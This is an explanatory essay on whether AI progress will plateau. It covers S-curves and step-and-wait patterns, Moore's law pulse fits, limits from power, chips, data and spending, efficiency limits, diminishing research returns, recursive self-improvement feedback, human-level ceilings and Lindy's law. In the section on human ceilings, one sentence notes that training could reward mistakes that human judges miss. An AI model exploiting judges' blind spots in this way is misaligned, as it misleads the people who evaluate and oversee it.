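In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis examined 14 technologies in four markets and found results that contradicted the idea of a single performance S-curve. Performance tended to stay flat for long periods and then jump. The curves of rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once and sometimes not at all, whereas in the standard account a new technology starts below the old one and overtakes it once.

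Their later study, *Demystifying Disruption*, covered 36 technologies in seven markets and again found that performance curves crossed repeatedly and many rivals coexisted. The repeated crossings make it harder to identify a successor in advance, because a technology that has just taken the lead may lose it again.

Using the step-and-wait model they published in 2012, Sood and colleagues estimated that the efficiency of incandescent lamps stayed flat for about 20 years on average before rising by about 12%. For LEDs, the average wait was 3.6 years and the typical rise about 40%. Five flat years would therefore be strong evidence of trouble for LEDs but quite normal for incandescent lamps.

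Pauses were common enough that a forecast of no change over the last five years had a smaller typical error than the exponential, logistic, Bass or Gompertz curve. Over several decades, however, a forecast of no change would miss all the jumps.

Some of the pauses may come from how firms release products. Sood and colleagues measured the best product on the market, so a laboratory could improve a technology for years before the improvement appeared in their data.

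Computer chips show a similar pattern within the exponential growth known as Moore's law. In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) collected the highest number of transistors per square millimetre in Fairchild and Intel chips for each year from 1959 to 2013. They used density rather than transistor count because chips had also become larger, which raises the count without making transistors smaller.

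They fitted three models and compared them by corrected AIC, on which lower is better:

| Model | Corrected AIC |
|---|---|
| Two exponential phases, doubling every 17 and then every 33 months | -26 |
| Two logistic pulses, with midpoints in 1979 and 2008 | -40 |
| Six logistic pulses, with midpoints from 1966 to 2008 | -46 |

In the six-pulse model, density typically rose about tenfold in six years and then barely changed for at least three. The pulses' midpoints are 6 to 11 years apart. Burg and Ausubel tentatively link the pulses to inventions such as the silicon gate and deep-ultraviolet lithography, which uses short-wavelength light to print smaller circuits.

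The statistical case is weaker than the scores suggest. The paper's method for finding pulses looked for fast rises followed by flat stretches, and the six logistics use 18 parameters to fit about 55 yearly values. The paper also did not test the model on later data. The printed ceiling of the last pulse, 10^9.95 transistors per square millimetre, is probably a misprint, because it lies far outside its own confidence interval of 10^6.9 to 10^7.0.

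With a last ceiling of 10^7 transistors per square millimetre, the fitted ceilings rise by factors of 8 to 22, and density doubles about every 2.2 years on average between the first midpoint and the last. The industry exceeded that last ceiling. Apple's M1 chip of 2020, which TSMC manufactured, has 16 billion transistors on about 120 square millimetres, or more than 130 million per square millimetre, which is 13 times the fitted ceiling.

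### A multi-logistic forecast for AI

In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to AI by adding together three logistic curves, with midpoints in 1957, 1993 and mid-2024. They concluded that the current wave was growing fastest around 2024 and would fade around 2035–2040 unless a fundamental innovation replaced it.

Their data are the cumulative number of famous AI systems from 1950 to 2023, which does not measure how capable the systems are. A system that can do a month of work counts as much as one that recognises handwriting. Epoch AI found that growth in several measures of ability sped up around 2024, and the number of famous systems could level off while those measures kept rising.

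This fit, too, puts the midpoint close to the present. The data end in 2023, when the third wave had reached 42% of its fitted ceiling, so its upper half is a forecast. Jin and colleagues treat a wave as finished once it reaches about 97% of its ceiling, so the dates for its end follow from the symmetry of the logistic.

The models were compared only on the data used to fit them. For the full series, the multi-logistic model scored 168.55 on AIC and a log-periodic power law scored 168.88, a negligible difference. Physicists have used the log-periodic power law to describe financial bubbles, and in its usual form growth accelerates towards a finite date. The data therefore barely distinguish it from the multi-logistic model, in which growth levels off at a ceiling.

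As a check, Jin and colleagues fitted a logistic to the cumulative number of AI papers and again got a midpoint in late 2024. But research papers and famous systems come from the same boom, and both series stop in 2023. Jin and colleagues also expect data and computing to become bottlenecks after 2035, because the fitted curves for internet users and transistors per graphics chip level off around then. The number of internet users has a ceiling, but each user can produce more data. A better estimate has to start with the supply of data and computing.

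### Power, chips, data and money

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that power, chips and data would allow a training run of about 2 × 10^29 arithmetic operations by 2030, about 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4. Epoch expected power and chip production to be the tightest limits. The estimate is a limit on what developers can do by a certain date, and that limit rises as companies build more power stations and chip factories.

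The power needed to train AI models has grown quickly. In 2025 the research institute EPRI and Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. If it drew 8 gigawatts and the figure doubled every year afterward, one run would draw about 500 gigawatts by 2036, as much as the United States now uses on average. Well before then, developers would have to accept slower growth in power or make their chips and methods more efficient.

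Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that the world's total AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. The compute used in individual training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, although data since 2024 are scarce. If both trends continued, a run that used 1% of world capacity today would need all of it in 11 to 24 years. Chip production is therefore a more important trend to watch than the gap between the two growth rates, which is not an urgent limit.

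Data are harder to measure. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text, and expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning, in which models generate their own attempts at problems. Cunningham and colleagues think that better filtering of old text may be a one-time gain, but that developers could create more training problems, possibly with the help of AI. They still list data among the main reasons progress might slow.

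World output sets a wider but firmer bound on spending. If the industry spent 0.5% of world output and tripled its spending every year, it would spend 13.5% after three years, about 40% after four and more than 100% after five. Cunningham and colleagues report that revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year, but that outside investors finance most of their spending. Those investors could stop paying long before spending reached the limit of world output. Local opposition can also slow construction. At least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

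Slower growth in an input does not always slow output by the same amount. In a 2025 model, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker assumed that progress in algorithms also depends on compute, and derived that growth in AI time horizons is proportional to growth in compute. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute, they found that a one-month horizon at 80% reliability could arrive seven years later than under a simple extrapolation. The delay would be shorter if algorithms can keep improving without more compute.

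### How much more efficient computers could become

Physics also limits how much computing a joule of energy can power. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can perform about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule. If each operation had to erase 1,000 bits, a machine operating at Landauer's limit could perform about 250,000 times as many operations per joule as the H100.

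Real chips will reach other limits first. In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated the maximum efficiency of CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all chips, from the energy lost in switching, wiring and leakage. Their central estimate was about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time, and newer chips are closer to that limit.

If efficiency doubled every two years, a 200-fold gain would take about 15 years and a 250,000-fold gain about 36. The 200-fold limit applies to CMOS, while reaching the 250,000-fold limit would require a very different kind of machine. As with aircraft engines, the lower limit is the better forecast only if no successor technology arrives.

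These limits apply to operations per joule. They do not determine how capable an AI model could become, because a better algorithm can achieve more with the same number of operations.

### How rising effort hides damping

Steady growth can hide diminishing returns if effort rises fast enough to offset them. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues describe growth as research effort multiplied by research productivity. They estimate that sustaining Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Transistor counts kept doubling, but each researcher contributed a much smaller percentage gain.

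A simple model of technological growth is y'/y = c S y^(-β), where y is the level of technology, S is research effort, c is a constant and β measures how strongly growth slows as y rises. Doubling every two years is a continuous growth rate of about 35% a year, and an 18-fold increase in effort over 43 years is 6.7% a year. The growth rate of y stays constant only if S grows β times as fast as y, so β must be 6.7/35, or 0.19.

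If effort then stopped growing, the relative growth rate after t years would be 35%/(1 + 0.067t), which halves in 15 years and falls to a third in 30. The transistor count would grow roughly as the fifth power of time, with no ceiling. The same damping was present throughout the exponential period, but it could be seen only by plotting transistors against effort instead of time.

Cunningham and colleagues note that ideas also become harder to find in other traditional industries, including agriculture. Estimates for software and AI algorithms likewise suggest that progress would not accelerate if the research workforce stayed constant. AI research differs in that better AI can do some of the research.

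### Whether AI can supply its own research effort

Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would be strong enough to keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and chips. They measure ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where one point is roughly the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

The loop has three steps:

- A more capable model increases research effort.
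- More research effort makes algorithms more efficient.
- More efficient algorithms make the next model more capable.

For the second step, they assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled every year, so a 1% rise in effort eventually brings a 1% rise in efficiency. For the third, they estimate that a 1% rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points of ability. An extra point of ability must therefore raise research effort by about 15% to produce another point. If it raises effort by more than that, each round of improvement leads to a larger one.

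Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate for the first step is 9% per point of ability. Ability rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's staff reported that a recent model made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, because the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high.

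At 9%, one point of improvement leads to about 0.56 further points, those lead to about 0.32, and so on. In the long run this would multiply growth from outside inputs by about 2.3, but growth would still slow if those inputs stopped growing. In the notation used earlier for population, b would be below zero.

The comparison with the 15% threshold is sensitive to the assumed growth rates. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has grown tenfold a year. Using that instead of threefold lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect of ability on research has been increasing.

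Even a feedback loop above the threshold could produce only a temporary acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part infinitely efficient would only double overall efficiency. Experiments could be a similar bottleneck, since AI systems that produce research ideas quickly still need chips to test them.

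*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help with the apple harvest but pick only the low-hanging fruit. If so, early gains could be a poor guide to later ones. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, offers some evidence. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast, and METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that each 1% gain took roughly 16 hours of human work. AI agents made only small contributions when METR tested them on an already highly optimised version.

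In a note from METR (2026), two of the nine economists who wrote the paper call their calibration very loose. They do not find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimates therefore do not support a confident forecast of either a plateau or a singularity at a finite date.

### Human performance as a ceiling

Another proposed limit is human ability. Language models learn largely from what people have written, so they might approach the level of the best human experts and stop there.

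Game-playing programs have surpassed the best human players. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, about three decades after the first programs entered human tournaments. Chess programs have kept improving and now beat every human player. In Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in March 2016. By October 2017, its successor AlphaGo Zero had beaten the version that played Lee by 100 games to none.

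AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by playing against itself. DeepMind also trained a similar network to imitate human professionals. That network was better at predicting their moves but lost to AlphaGo Zero. Imitation may therefore have a ceiling near human level, while learning from results can go further.

Perfect play is the ceiling on performance in a game. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that draughts on the standard 64-square board is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so no program can beat a perfect opponent. This limit comes from the rules of the game and has no particular connection with human ability.

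Games are an unusually favourable case because the rules are complete, a program can play millions of times, and the winner is clear. A program cannot run millions of clinical trials or test a new law on millions of countries. Progress beyond human level may be slower where feedback is slow or people have to judge the result, and training could even reward mistakes that human judges miss.

A model that learns by imitation can also outperform its sources. If three experts are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. A model that learns from all three could do better than any of them by averaging out their mistakes, but averaging would not correct an error they all share.

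Recent results on AI research are mixed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, leading models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but still do badly on complex debugging. When Anthropic compared research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview's choices beat the human researchers' 64% of the time, up from 50% for models from 2025. These results suggest that limits differ by task, and that AI passes human level first on tasks that are easy to check.

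A test can create a false ceiling at human level. If graders treat an expert's answer as correct, a better answer may score no higher.

### How long an unexplained trend should last

Alexander recommends understanding the process behind a trend where possible. For people who distrust all such models of AI, he offers Lindy's law as a fallback. If the current trend is dated from 2019, it is seven years old, and the law gives it a 2/9 (22%) chance of ending within the next two years.

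The physicist J. Richard Gott published a version of the argument in 1993. Suppose a trend has lasted T years so far and will last D years in total. If the observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's life, T/D is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least s more years if D is at least T + s, which is the same as T/D being at most T/(T + s). The probability of that is T/(T + s). On this assumption, a trend that is 7 years old has a 7/9 chance of lasting at least 2 more years and a 2/9 chance of ending sooner.

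The median remaining time is seven years, but the mean is infinite because the chance of lasting another s years falls so slowly as s grows that very long durations keep adding to the average. If outside evidence ruled out more than 30 further years, the mean would be about 12 years.

Alexander says the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", which is consistent with the 22% only if "average" means the median. A steeper version of the same distribution, in which the chance of surviving is (T/(T + s))², has a mean of seven years, but it gives a 40% chance of an end within two years and a median of only 2.9 years. Choosing between these versions requires an assumption about how long trends usually last.

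The rule also gives very wide ranges. For a seven-year-old trend, the central 95% range for the remaining time is about two months to 273 years. Counting from the rise of deep learning in 2012 instead of from 2019 lowers the chance that the trend ends within two years to about 13%. Counting from the acceleration around 2024 raises it to 50%. Alexander himself says to measure from the last change in the trend.

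The moments when people encounter a trend may also not be random. A trend attracts attention after it has produced impressive results, and forecasters argue most about its end when they think it is slowing. Either effect could make the present an unusual point in the trend's course.

Lindy's law is also weak when growth uses up a limited input. Under the law, the chance of a trend ending soon falls as the trend gets older, from about 14% a year at age seven to 7% at age fourteen. But if power use doubles every year, each year brings the trend closer to the limit of supply. A forecaster who knows how quickly power, chips or money must grow has reason to expect the risk of an end to rise with age, even if past performance shows no sign of slowing.
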